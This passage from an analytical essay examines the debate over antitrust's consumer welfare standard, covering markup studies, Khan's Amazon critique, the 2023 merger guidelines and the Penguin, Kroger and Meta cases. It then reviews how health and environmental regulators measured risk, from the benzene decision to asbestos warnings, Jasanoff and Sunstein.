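Other studies look at the whole economy. A markup is the amount by which a company's price exceeds its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup among publicly traded American companies rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. An earlier version, which Hovenkamp cites, estimated a rise from 18 to 67 percent.

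Company accounts do not list marginal cost, so the study inferred it. Suppose a company sells 100 units at $2 each and spends $120 on materials and production workers. If spending 1 percent more on these inputs, or $1.20, yields 0.85 percent more output, or 0.85 units, then an extra unit costs about $1.41. The $2 price is 42 percent above that.

Now suppose the company spends $20 less on production workers and $20 more on software and marketing, which its accounts list as overhead. The main calculation leaves out overhead, so an extra unit now appears to cost about $1.18. The markup appears to be 70 percent, even though the company's price and total spending have not changed. The economist James Traina made this criticism in 2018 and found that markups rose much less when he counted overhead as a production cost. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger point out that average profits also rose, from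 1 to 8 percent of sales, which a change in accounting categories would not explain.

Even if markups did rise this much, antitrust may not be the main reason. The median company's markup barely changed. The increase came from companies whose markups were already high and from their growing share of sales. Hovenkamp thinks lenient antitrust contributed, but lists other possible causes, including technologies with high fixed costs, weaker unions and a greater variety of products. The studies of individual mergers are better evidence about enforcement because they compare prices before and after a decision officials made.

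### Whether the standard was the cause

Hovenkamp finds it hard to name a single American case where choosing between consumer surplus and total surplus changed the result. He instead blames Bork's assumptions about evidence. Bork wanted courts to presume, without proof, that most business practices saved money, but demanded strict proof of harm. Carl Shapiro, a former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in *Antitrust in a Time of Populism* (2018) for stricter merger enforcement under the existing standard, which he thinks also protects suppliers and workers. The law professor Marina Lao, in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Consumer Welfare… A Technocrat & A Populist Walk Into A Bar* (2019), agrees that enforcement has been too weak but attributes this mainly to practical problems. Lack of money was probably one of them. The FTC's staff fell from about 1,700 in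 the late 1970s to about 1,100 in the late 2010s, while the economy more than doubled in size.

The price studies support these defenders. If officials allowed mergers that raised prices, a standard that requires them to prevent higher prices can't be the cause. Courts could also have kept the standard and required less proof, for example by relying more on the 30 percent presumption from the Philadelphia bank case. But the standard and the heavy burdens of proof were not entirely separate, because Bork promoted both and they gained influence together. Petit and Radic, who defend the standard, concede that some American courts may have read it too literally.

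The defense is weaker on wages. In an interview in the same issue of the CPI Antitrust Chronicle, the law professor Eleanor Fox says the word "consumer" needs "a lot of stretching" to include workers. To address this, Hovenkamp would judge harm by output instead of price. If factories make more toasters, shoppers pay less and the factories need more workers, so the same measure protects both groups.

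That measure can still miss a local harm. If the two industrial bakeries merged, they would employ fewer bakers and make less bread, but bakeries in other states would make up the difference, so the total output of bread would hardly change. Officials would notice the harm only if they counted jobs or hours in the local labor market, and a standard named after consumers gave them little reason to do that. The standard probably helps explain why so few officials looked for harm to wages, although it did not prohibit claims about it.

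Petit and Radic compare the United States with Europe to argue that courts matter more than the standard. They say European competition law refers to consumer welfare more than American law does, yet European authorities find more violations because they need less hard evidence. But the two systems reached the same result on privacy. The European Commission treated WhatsApp users' privacy as outside competition law, much as the FTC had treated privacy in the Google case. A lower burden of proof would not have helped, because neither authority would have counted a loss of privacy by itself as a harm, even if someone had proved it.

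Both authorities could reasonably leave privacy to other laws if those laws were adequate. When Facebook bought WhatsApp, Europe had a general data protection law but the United States did not, although Harbour and the FTC majority had agreed seven years earlier that privacy needed a broader solution than merger review.

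## The attempt to widen what antitrust recognizes, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Lina Khan, then a law student, argued that American antitrust officials could not recognize the danger in Amazon's growth because they judged companies mainly by their prices. Khan, who became chair of the FTC in 2021, and Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division from 2021 to 2024, wanted to replace the consumer welfare standard with a protection-of-competition standard. They rewrote the merger guidelines and pursued cases on behalf of authors and workers, but judges mostly kept requiring the same kinds of proof.

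### Khan's argument about Amazon

In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), Khan pointed out that Amazon had lost money in each of its first seven years and in two of the five years before she wrote, yet its shares traded at more than 900 times its earnings. The recoupment test from *Brooke Group* reflects an assumption that companies will rarely sell below cost for long, because they will rarely get the money back. Khan argued that a company can wait many years to recover its losses if its investors reward growth instead of profit.

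Her main example was e-books. After Amazon launched its Kindle reader in 2007, it sold bestsellers for $9.99 and sometimes paid publishers $14.99 for the same title. Through 2009 it sold about 90 percent of all e-books. The Justice Department investigated these prices and found no persuasive evidence of predation, because Amazon's e-book business as a whole made a profit.

Khan thought the department had treated e-books too much like ordinary goods. An early sale is worth much more to Amazon than a sale of cheap socks is to Walmart, because the sock buyer can easily shop elsewhere next time, while a Kindle owner can't use the device to read e-books from Barnes & Noble. Amazon also starts to learn what that customer likes to read.

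Amazon could also recover its losses in ways a court would probably miss. Suppose it loses $5 on a bestseller and later makes an extra 50 cents on each of ten academic books. It has broken even, but judges generally look for a price increase on the product the company sold at a loss. By one count Amazon changed its prices more than 2.5 million times a day, so even someone who knew where to look might not find the increase.

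Khan's other concern was that Amazon runs a marketplace for other sellers and competes with them there. It can see which of their products sell well and then offer its own versions. A test based on price would not treat this as a harm, because shoppers may pay less for Amazon's version. Khan also argued that officials who wait for prices to rise will act only after a company has become powerful, when competition is hardest to restore. She thought that even someone who cared only about consumers therefore had a reason to examine a market's structure.

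She proposed that courts presume predation when a dominant platform sells below cost. A platform with more than about 40 percent of a market might count as dominant, and it could defend itself by showing, for example, that it was matching a competitor's price. She also suggested banning dominant platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them. Alternatively, she wrote, the government could accept that these platforms are monopolies and regulate them as common carriers, like railroads.

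The evidence that Amazon had recouped its losses was thin. Khan cited a press report that Amazon had raised the prices of some scholarly and small-press books, and she acknowledged that there was no public evidence that it charged different customers different prices. Under her presumption, plaintiffs would not have had to prove recoupment, but companies could have been sued over price cuts that never led to higher prices. Readers gained from $9.99 bestsellers, at least at first.

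The courts did not adopt Khan's presumption. When the FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, with Khan as chair, it did not rely on a claim of predatory pricing. It accused Amazon of punishing sellers who offered lower prices on other websites, and of pushing sellers to use its delivery service to qualify their products for Prime. The FTC argued that these practices raised prices for shoppers, a harm Robert Bork would have recognized.

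### What a plaintiff would have to prove

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University who later advised President Biden on competition, proposed the alternative standard in *After Consumer Welfare, Now What?* (2018). Judges would ask whether a company's conduct is part of the competitive process or is meant to "suppress or even destroy competition." Wu compared judges to referees, who call fouls but don't decide what the score should be. Gregory Werden, an economist who spent four decades at the Justice Department, published a more detailed version in 2024. If the conduct is not obviously good or bad for competition, the judge would consider its immediate effect on other companies' opportunities and incentives to compete.

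| | Consumer welfare standard | Protection-of-competition standard |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Plaintiff usually has to define a market and show power in it | The same |
| Harm | Usually higher prices, lower output or worse quality | Rivals have less opportunity or incentive to compete |
| Company's defense | The practice lowers prices, raises output or saves costs | The practice increases competition enough to offset the harm |

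Under Werden's standard, the plaintiff would still have to explain how competition works in the market and how the practice weakens it, but would not have to prove a final effect on prices or output. In the American Express case, Discover's failed attempt to win business with lower fees would probably have been enough to get the government past the first step, without proof about the net price of card transactions.

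Werden drops the final effect mainly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the practice. Apple and Google both defended themselves in recent cases by pointing out that output had grown. The trial judge in Apple's case noted that the growth might have come from innovation across the industry.

The consumer welfare and protection-of-competition standards differ most over which defenses they accept from a company. In a case brought by Epic Games, a federal appeals court upheld Apple's exclusion of Epic's app store, partly because Apple said it was protecting its intellectual property. Glick and colleagues argue that this defense would fail under the protection-of-competition standard, since protecting a patent doesn't increase competition. If Epic had infringed Apple's patents, Apple could have sued, but it would have had to prove that the patents were valid.

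Glick and colleagues also concede that neither Wu nor Werden explains satisfactorily where fair competition ends. Werden has proposed condemning conduct that would make no economic sense unless it excluded rivals. But suppose a phone company spends $10 million on a redesign that slightly improves the battery and stops competitors' headphones from working. The better battery brings in $11 million, and excluding the headphones brings in another $100 million. The redesign would have made a $1 million profit without excluding anyone, so it passes the test. The economist Steven Salop has raised this kind of objection.

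### The 2023 merger guidelines

The FTC and the Justice Department issued new merger guidelines in December 2023. The guidelines defined competition as a process of rivalry that leads businesses, among other things, to "improve wages and working conditions." Officials would examine whether a merger reduced competition for workers, and would not count savings that came from paying workers less because they had fewer employers to choose from.

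The agencies also made it easier to presume harm. Under the 2010 guidelines, they presumed that a merger was likely to increase market power if it raised the HHI by more than 200 points to above 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered these figures to 100 and 1,800, which the Justice Department had used in 1982. They also added a presumption, based on the Philadelphia bank decision of 1963, against a merger that gives a company more than 30 percent of a market and raises the HHI by more than 100. If two companies with 10 and 8 percent of a market merge and the HHI rises by 160 points to 2,000, officials now presume harm, whereas under the 2010 guidelines they would have had to build the case without a presumption.

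Companies also have less room to defend a merger by citing its cost savings. In 2010 they could argue that lower costs would keep prices from rising. Since 2023 they have had to show that the savings prevent a loss of competition, and Glick and colleagues think proof of lower costs alone would arguably not be enough.

The merger of the two industrial bakeries would far exceed the new HHI limits for local bakers' jobs, so officials could presume harm even if bread prices stayed the same. But they would first have to persuade a judge that these jobs form a market. They would also have to find out about the merger, and companies still do not have to provide information about workers on the notification form. McDermott's *US M&A activity* reports that the agencies have had to go back to accepting the older, shorter form, at least for now.

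The guidelines stayed in effect after the change of president in 2025. The FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, confirmed this in a February 2025 memo to staff. According to the FTC, he thought that rewriting guidelines too often would cost money and undermine the agencies' credibility. MLex reported in *DOJ antitrust division to continue to use 2023 M&A guidelines* that the Justice Department's antitrust division had also decided to keep them "until further notice." ITIF, a technology policy think tank, called the decision a blunder in *The Merger Guidelines Memoranda* (2025) and blamed the guidelines on misplaced fears about concentration. In April 2026, Glick and colleagues still treated the 2023 version as the latest.

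Enforcement has changed more than the guidelines have. The law firm McDermott notes that Ferguson's FTC is more willing to settle merger cases than Biden's was. In 2026 the Justice Department introduced a faster merger review option, which lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* saw as friendlier to business.

### Authors and grocery workers

The government's clearest victory for people who sell their work came before the new guidelines. Penguin Random House, the largest American book publisher, agreed in 2020 to buy Simon & Schuster for about $2.2 billion. The Justice Department argued that authors would get smaller advances, the money that publishers pay them before a book comes out, and did not argue that readers would pay more.

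Judge Florence Pan blocked the merger in October 2022. She accepted a market for the rights to books with advances of at least $250,000, although the publishers called that cutoff arbitrary. The merged company would have had about 49 percent of this market, and the HHI would have risen by nearly 900 points to more than 3,100. Pan therefore presumed harm under the existing case law. Penguin had promised to let Simon & Schuster's editors keep bidding against its own, but she gave the promise little weight because the company could break it.

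Pan reached this result under the existing standard. She applied the usual tests for a product market to the market for authors' work, and the publishers' own records showed how often they had bid for the same books. Authors with large advances also usually have agents who run auctions, which leave much better evidence of competition than the hiring of a supermarket cashier does.

Kroger's proposed $24.6 billion purchase of another supermarket chain, Albertsons, was a harder test. Many of the two companies' workers belonged to unions. If workers at one chain went on strike, shoppers could go to the other, so each chain had a reason to settle. The FTC sued in February 2024, arguing that the merger would remove this pressure and worsen pay and conditions. Its theory did not depend on workers changing jobs, so it was harder to use ordinary hiring data to measure how strongly the two employers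 competed.

In December 2024 Judge Adrienne Nelson blocked Kroger's purchase of Albertsons because of its likely effect on shoppers, and Albertsons called off the deal the next day. She did not rule out claims about workers but did not base her decision on them. The FTC had offered much less economic evidence about wages than about groceries. The workers kept two competing employers because the merger was also likely to harm shoppers. If the chains had sold food in different cities but hired workers in the same city, the labor claim would have had to succeed on its own.

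### The ruling for Meta

The FTC sued Facebook, now called Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which officials had allowed years earlier. The FTC argued that Facebook had bought companies that might have become serious rivals. That argument fits a protection-of-competition standard well, because the harm is the loss of rivalry.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, after a six-week trial. The FTC had sued under a part of its statute that, in his view, only lets it stop current or imminent violations, so it had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly. Proof that Meta had one in the past was not enough, according to passages from the opinion in Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025).

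The FTC had defined the market as apps for sharing with friends and family, but Boasberg decided that Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube. He relied heavily on Meta's own experiments, which measured where people spent their time when they used Facebook or Instagram less. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which favors stronger enforcement, objects to the weight he gave those experiments and wants the appeals court to order a new analysis.

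Because the apps are free, measuring how people spend their time is a reasonable substitute for testing a price increase. But a person who watches TikTok when Facebook is unavailable may still have no other way to see a cousin's wedding photos. Meta points out that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, as MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports. That supports Boasberg's view of what the apps have become, but it can't show whether they would have changed the same way if Instagram had remained a competitor.

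The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal. In May it argued that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case went to trial. More than two dozen state attorneys general supported the appeal, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other groups sided with Meta. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by August 27, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta. The FTC was still pursuing the appeal in early October.

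Changing the goal of antitrust would probably not have won the FTC its case at trial. The FTC lost because of the date at which it had to prove a monopoly and the competitors it had to include in the market, not because Boasberg rejected the idea that buying a future rival can be a harm. It would have faced both issues under Wu's or Werden's standard.

### Data protection in a German competition case

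European officials had more success recognizing a harm they had previously excluded. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other websites without the users' voluntary consent. It considered the practice an abuse of Facebook's dominant position. Facebook argued that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had broken data protection law.

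In July 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* that a competition authority may find a breach of data protection law if it needs that finding to decide whether a dominant company has abused its position. The authority must cooperate with the data protection authorities and can't contradict their decisions. The court reasoned that access to personal data had become an important part of competition between digital companies, so ignoring data protection rules would make competition law less effective. Meta gave users more control over how it combined their data, and the Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024.

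The 2023 ruling concerned abuse by a dominant company, not a merger, so it did not directly overturn the European Commission's approach to privacy in the WhatsApp review. But it gave competition officials a way to address a loss of privacy without calculating what the privacy was worth. Data protection law already specified what counted as valid consent, so officials could compare the company's conduct with that rule. The FTC has no general federal privacy law to use in the same way.

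### The debate in 2026

Glick and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the protection-of-competition standard, conclude that it overlaps widely with the consumer welfare standard and that the choice between them rarely decides a case. The standards differ most at the second step of a rule-of-reason case, but Glick and colleagues cite the law professor Michael Carrier, who found in 2009 that courts disposed of 97 percent of such cases at the first step.

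The choice of standard could still matter despite this figure. Plaintiffs usually lose at the first step because they can't prove harm. Some of those plaintiffs would win if judges accepted damage to rivalry as proof and stopped looking for effects on prices, but nearly all would still lose if judges announced a new goal and asked for the same evidence.

Europe had earlier changed its antitrust practice without formally declaring consumer welfare to be the goal. According to ProMarket's *Consumer Welfare Is Dead* (2023), economists in the early 2000s persuaded European officials to give more weight to efficiency, and officials came to accept a beneficial explanation for almost anything a dominant company did.

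Defenders of the consumer welfare standard think it has grown stronger. In *How China Accidentally Made Consumer Welfare Cool Again* (2026), Takigawa and Radic argue that its critics changed the political conversation much more than the law, because courts kept relying on economic evidence. They add that rivalry with China has made governments value innovation and efficiency more. Developing AI models and computer chips involves enormous fixed costs, and some of America's main advantages in AI depend on the large companies that critics want to restrain. The European Commission's 2026 draft merger guidelines also make efficiency more central.

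The rulings in the Meta and Kroger cases support the first part of this argument. The part about China is a weaker reason to prefer one standard over the other, because a large company may be better able to pay for research but may also have less incentive to do it once it has bought its rivals. Takigawa and Radic themselves say the right question is whether a company's conduct harms competition and innovation, which is close to the question Wu wants judges to ask.

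Some people who want stricter enforcement also oppose the new standard. Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, agrees that courts have enforced antitrust law too weakly, but he sees consumer welfare as a way to settle what "competition" means in unclear cases. Baker worries in *A Competitive Process Goal Won't Strengthen Antitrust* that the new standard is so vague that judges who dislike intervention could use it to weaken the law further. For example, a judge could decide that a merger that reduced the number of companies in a market from five to four had left the competitive process intact, even if it raised prices.

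Kanter argued that measuring welfare had turned antitrust into "a narrow technical exercise" and that officials usually can't quantify its other benefits, such as its support for democracy. But he and Khan could change only the agencies' methods. Judges can change the burden of proof by overruling earlier decisions, and Congress can by passing a law. Takigawa and Radic cite reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley may reintroduce a bill that would restrict how large technology companies expand into neighboring markets and require their products to work with those of rivals. The government could enforce those rules without proving that a company had harmed consumers.

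## What studies of health and environmental regulation found about measurement, 1970s to 2010s

In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a new limit on benzene in workplaces because the government had not shown that workers faced a significant risk under the old one. Health and environmental agencies increasingly relied on numerical estimates of risk, as part of the spread of what Berman calls the economic style of reasoning. They had the same difficulty defining, measuring and proving harm as merger officials, though the harms were usually illness and death instead of higher prices. Historians, lawyers and sociologists have studied which harms numerical risk estimates leave out, and the law professor Margot Kaminski has since applied some of this research to AI.

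### The benzene decision

Benzene is an industrial chemical, also found in gasoline, that can cause leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. It had strong evidence of leukemia among workers who had breathed much more than 10 ppm, but very little at lower levels. Its policy on cancer-causing substances didn't require such evidence. OSHA presumed that no amount was safe unless someone proved otherwise, much like a structural presumption in merger law, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage.

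In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, the justices rejected the new limit 5 to 4, with no majority opinion. The lead opinion (Stevens, 1980) held that a safe workplace is not necessarily free of risk. OSHA therefore had to find a significant risk before it could tighten the limit, and Stevens thought it had to show that such a risk was more likely than not. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. He left OSHA to judge the risks in between and said the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket." OSHA has since generally treated one death per thousand workers over a working life as significant, although Stevens offered the figure only as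 an example.

The best evidence about low exposures to benzene came from a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers. Three had died of leukemia, compared with about 0.2 expected deaths, and none of the three appeared to have been exposed to more than 9 ppm of benzene. But all three had probably worked with other dangerous chemicals, and the study found no leukemia deaths among workers who had breathed much more benzene. The researchers concluded that the study did not prove a link.

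An industry witness estimated that exposure at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is about one death per 2,000 workers, half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. OSHA dismissed the estimate as too low and said nobody could calculate the benefits precisely. It refused to offer its own estimate, and so gave up its best chance of meeting the Court's test.

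Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that scientists often could not say how large a risk was, so requiring proof that it was significant would put "the burden of medical uncertainty" on workers. Stevens answered that OSHA could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them, and did not have to wait for deaths before acting.

In 1981, in a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that OSHA did not have to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits. But OSHA still had to show a significant risk, which in practice meant producing numbers. In 1987, nine years after first issuing the 1 ppm benzene limit that the Court had rejected, OSHA adopted it again. This time it supported the limit with estimates that a working life at 10 ppm would cause dozens of extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers. Many workers were already breathing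 far less than 10 ppm, so the delay probably caused fewer deaths than those estimates suggest.

Regulators had other reasons besides the benzene decision to adopt numerical methods. In 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published criteria for 64 water pollutants, which it describes as its first use of numerical methods on a large number of cancer-causing substances.

In 1985 OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify limiting dust in mills that process cottonseed, but it kept a requirement for regular medical checks of workers. Medical experts had unanimously recommended the checks and agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance, according to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing. The checks would protect unusually sensitive workers and provide data to measure the risk. A federal appeals court upheld the requirement. Justice Stevens had earlier suggested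 that monitoring could serve as a backstop if a limit proved too lenient. The FTC could have similarly defended its proposed questions about merging companies' workers as a way to learn whether there was a harm to prove.

### Policy choices inside the science

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) proposed keeping politics out of these calculations by separating risk assessment, which estimates how dangerous something is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* lists the four parts of an assessment. For benzene, officials would ask whether it can cause leukemia (hazard identification), how the risk changes with the amount inhaled (dose-response assessment), and how many people inhale how much (exposure assessment). They would then combine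 the answers into an estimate of the harm (risk characterization), and only afterward consider the cost of a stricter limit.

The committee knew this separation could not be complete. It listed dozens of points in an assessment where the evidence is insufficient and someone has to choose an assumption. For example, officials may need to estimate a chemical's cancer risk at 1 ppm from a study in which it gave cancer to 10 percent of laboratory animals at 100 ppm.

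| Assumption about low doses | Estimated risk at 1 ppm |
|---|---|
| Risk is proportional to the dose | 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk is proportional to the square of the dose | 1 in 100,000 |
| Doses below 5 ppm are harmless | None |

All three assumptions fit the experiment. Testing them directly could take millions of animals, so officials usually have to choose without that test. A cautious official might choose the first, and the estimated risk would then reach the level in Stevens's example. Under either of the others, it would be far lower.

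In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, law professor Wendy Wagner (1995) accused agencies of hiding such choices. One of her main examples was the EPA's 1979 limit on ozone in the air. The agency's scientists could not agree on a number, and could defend values from 0.08 to 0.25 ppm. The White House worried about the economy, while health officials wanted a strict limit. Douglas Costle, who ran the EPA, settled on 0.12 and later admitted that the choice "was a value judgment." But the EPA's published explanation consisted of fifteen pages of scientific argument and four sentences on the economic effects.

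Costle had a legal reason to say little about money, because the EPA interpreted the Clean Air Act as forbidding it to consider costs when it set the limit. A federal court later agreed. Wagner thinks the law encouraged this behavior by requiring an answer that science could not give. She also found cases in which nobody seemed to be hiding anything. For example, scientists at OSHA and the EPA drew different conclusions from the same benzene studies, probably because they had unknowingly filled gaps in the evidence with different assumptions.

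When agencies disguise a policy choice as science, outsiders find it hard to challenge. Someone who wants cleaner air has to dispute lung studies, when the real disagreement is about how much illness to tolerate to save a given amount of money. Wagner also blames the practice for long delays. By 1987, agencies had acted on fewer than 15 percent of the chemicals that Congress's technology advisers considered serious candidates for regulation under science-based laws. Laws that required companies to install the best available equipment produced about three times as many final standards in the same time. Officials can apply these laws without estimating the risk, but the laws can require too much of a company whose pollution is harmless and too little of one whose pollution is deadly.

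In *The Reverse Science Charade*, Conrad (2003) praised Wagner's article as one of the most significant in its field but warned of the opposite problem, that officials can call something a policy choice to avoid dealing with scientific evidence. Conrad was a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, which has an obvious interest in that argument. The danger is still real, because an agency that has adopted a cautious assumption has little reason to welcome a study that might replace it.

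### Why officials want numbers

The agencies Wagner described presented their choices as science partly to protect themselves from critics. The historian Theodore Porter found the same motive in the early history of cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's expected gains and losses in dollars. His chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* is about the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and harbors. Early in the twentieth century, the Corps had little need for standard methods because people trusted it and usually accepted its figures. Around 1940, utility companies and railroads began to attack those figures because cheap public electricity and new shipping routes threatened their business, and they could afford their own experts.

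The Corps could no longer rely on its reputation, so it needed rules that would lead any engineer to roughly the same answer. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) describes cost-benefit analysis as a response to distrust. Strict rules of calculation appeal most to officials whose judgment others do not accept. An antitrust official accused of bias by a company has a similar reason to prefer the HHI to a judgment about the company's power.

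Porter's account of why officials adopt numbers doesn't show whether the numbers are wrong. A calculation made for self-protection can still be good, and outsiders can check it. The Corps's rules also left room for politics. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Porter's main book on the subject, notes that the Corps had to look impartial while respecting the habits of Congress, whose members wanted dams in their districts. The review also warns against simply trusting officials. It blames Britain's mad cow epidemic largely on government complacency, including a failure to keep a database of infected cattle.

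### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, argues that officials often ask for a single number when nobody knows enough to provide one. He divides incomplete knowledge into four types, which this table illustrates with simplified examples.

| | Possible outcomes are clear | Possible outcomes are unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities are well known** | *Risk:* the failure of a machine part with a long service record | *Ambiguity:* a pesticide that will certainly raise crop yields and reduce wildlife, when people disagree about which matters more |
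| **Probabilities are not well known** | *Uncertainty:* a severe flood in a changing climate | *Ignorance:* damage to the ozone layer, before anyone suspected that spray cans could cause it |

In 1978, OSHA knew that leukemia was the danger from benzene, but it could not say how likely the disease was at low levels of exposure. The Supreme Court required it to show that the danger was significant, which would have been much easier if OSHA had been able to estimate that likelihood.

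Stirling's own example is his review of 63 peer-reviewed studies that put a price on the damage that coal, nuclear power and other energy sources do to health and the environment. Most gave a fairly narrow range of estimates. Food Governance's *Keep it complex* (2015) recounts that together they offered policymakers no clear consensus, because equally respectable studies disagreed enormously. An official could have justified almost any ranking of the technologies by citing the right study, and someone who read only that study would not have known how much its results depended on its assumptions.

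Stirling wants experts to report several answers and the assumptions behind each. That would make choices like Costle's visible, but someone would still have to choose, and a company opposing a rule could use the widest range of answers to argue for doing nothing.

### Studies that nobody pays for

Officials sometimes have no number because nobody has done the research. The sociologist David Hess uses the term "undone science" for studies that community groups or campaigners want but that governments and companies do not fund.

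Gwen Ottinger, who studies science and technology, found an example beside oil refineries in Louisiana. When the air smelled bad, residents collected samples in plastic buckets fitted with special bags. Each sample took only a few minutes to collect, but regulators mostly compared pollution with limits on daily or annual averages, so they could dismiss a high reading as irrelevant to whether a refinery had broken the rules.

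Suppose the air near a refinery usually contains 1 part per billion of benzene but reaches 100 for one hour every week. The average is only about 1.6, so the refinery would meet a limit of 3 on the annual average. Residents want to know whether the weekly peaks are making them ill. To find out, researchers would need continuous monitoring and a health study lasting years. The refinery has little reason to pay for these, and regulators don't need them to enforce the annual limit.

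Such a study might find that the peaks are harmless, so the lack of one does not prove that residents are right. But officials can easily mistake a lack of studies for a lack of harm. Economists did not widely measure employers' power over wages until the late 2010s, so before then a merger lawyer could truthfully have said there was little evidence of it.

### An early warning about asbestos

In 2001 the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* examined 14 cases in which people had warned of a danger long before governments acted. Peter Infante wrote the chapter on benzene, and OSHA had cited his research on leukemia in the 1970s. The asbestos chapter, by Gee and Greenberg, begins its history in the 1890s.

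Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who had died of lung disease after working in an asbestos factory. The man had said that ten people were working in the room when he started and that only he was still alive. Murray added that he had no evidence for this except the man's word.

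The committee left asbestos off the list of causes of disease for which workers could claim compensation. A factory inspector's observations and a dying man's memory would not have persuaded it. It was reasonable to doubt one man's story, but that doubt was also a reason to find out what had happened to the other nine, and nobody seems to have done so. The government did not properly study the problem until the late 1920s, when doctors found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in 1934 that the chances to discover and prevent the disease had been "badly missed."

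Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999. *The Precautionary Principle*, a review of the report by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen, cites a projection of 500,000 deaths by 2029 in six Western European countries. Controlling dust in response to the first warnings would probably have prevented many of these deaths. It would not have prevented all of them, since nobody in 1906 knew that asbestos also causes cancer.

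The editors chose cases where the warnings had proved right, so the report can't show how often early warnings are wrong. A second volume, in 2013, partly addressed this by reviewing 88 supposed false alarms. It classified only four as real false alarms, though it could include only alarms that someone had remembered and written about. An official who reads a warning like Deane's still can't reliably tell whether it is a false alarm.

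### Jasanoff's questions

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, thinks better calculations alone will not solve these problems. In *Technologies of Humility*, she proposes that governments also use methods designed for what experts do not know. Officials would ask how they had defined the problem, who was most vulnerable and why, who would gain or lose, and what people should learn from experience. She wants ordinary citizens to help answer these questions.

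One of her examples is chemical testing. Scientists have steadily improved their methods but have mostly tested one substance at a time, although people take in many at once. The three Dow workers with leukemia had probably encountered several dangerous chemicals, and the researchers treated this as a reason not to blame benzene. Someone who questioned how officials had defined the problem might have replied that the mixture was dangerous, whichever chemical was responsible.

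Jasanoff also discusses the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Afterward, the chemical industry learned the lessons that fit its existing methods and improved its safety procedures, but it did not develop a way to assess the risk of moving a technology to a country with very different working conditions.

In the benzene case, asking who would gain or lose would have drawn attention to gas stations. OSHA's rule did not cover the more than 795,000 people who worked at them and handled gasoline containing up to 2 percent benzene. But asking that question would not have settled what limit OSHA should set. Public meetings can also favor the best-organized groups, and a refinery's managers may find it easier to attend than its neighbors do. Jasanoff offers her methods as an addition to risk assessment, so officials would still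 need a rule for deciding.

### The defense of numbers

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, agrees that numbers can be crude but thinks the alternatives are usually worse. He mainly criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible danger before they have proof of it. Sunstein (2003) argues that the principle, taken seriously, "leads in no direction at all," because a precaution can be dangerous too. A country that bans the insecticide DDT to protect wildlife may lose a cheap way to kill the mosquitoes that spread malaria. If more people then die of malaria, they are victims of the precaution, but news stories about pesticides are less likely to mention them.

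In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein describes how people concentrate on a vivid danger and forget the costs of removing it. Listing the costs alongside the benefits helps correct this and can also restrain officials. In *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein (2021) notes that defenders see the method as an alternative to dogma, intuition and the power of interest groups.

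The benzene rule offers some support for Sunstein. Rubber factories could have met the new limit at an initial cost of about $1,390 per worker, while refineries that made benzene would have had to spend about $82,000 for each of 300 workers. OSHA imposed the same limit on both, partly for administrative convenience. Some unions thought certain industries could go well below 1 ppm. An agency that compared the costs and benefits for each industry might have set a stricter limit for the rubber factories, where most of the affected workers were.

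Sunstein's argument is stronger for estimating consequences than for putting a price on them. Telling officials that a rule would prevent 20 deaths can correct a mistaken fear or a mistaken sense of safety, but people who know all the facts can still disagree about how many dollars those deaths are worth.

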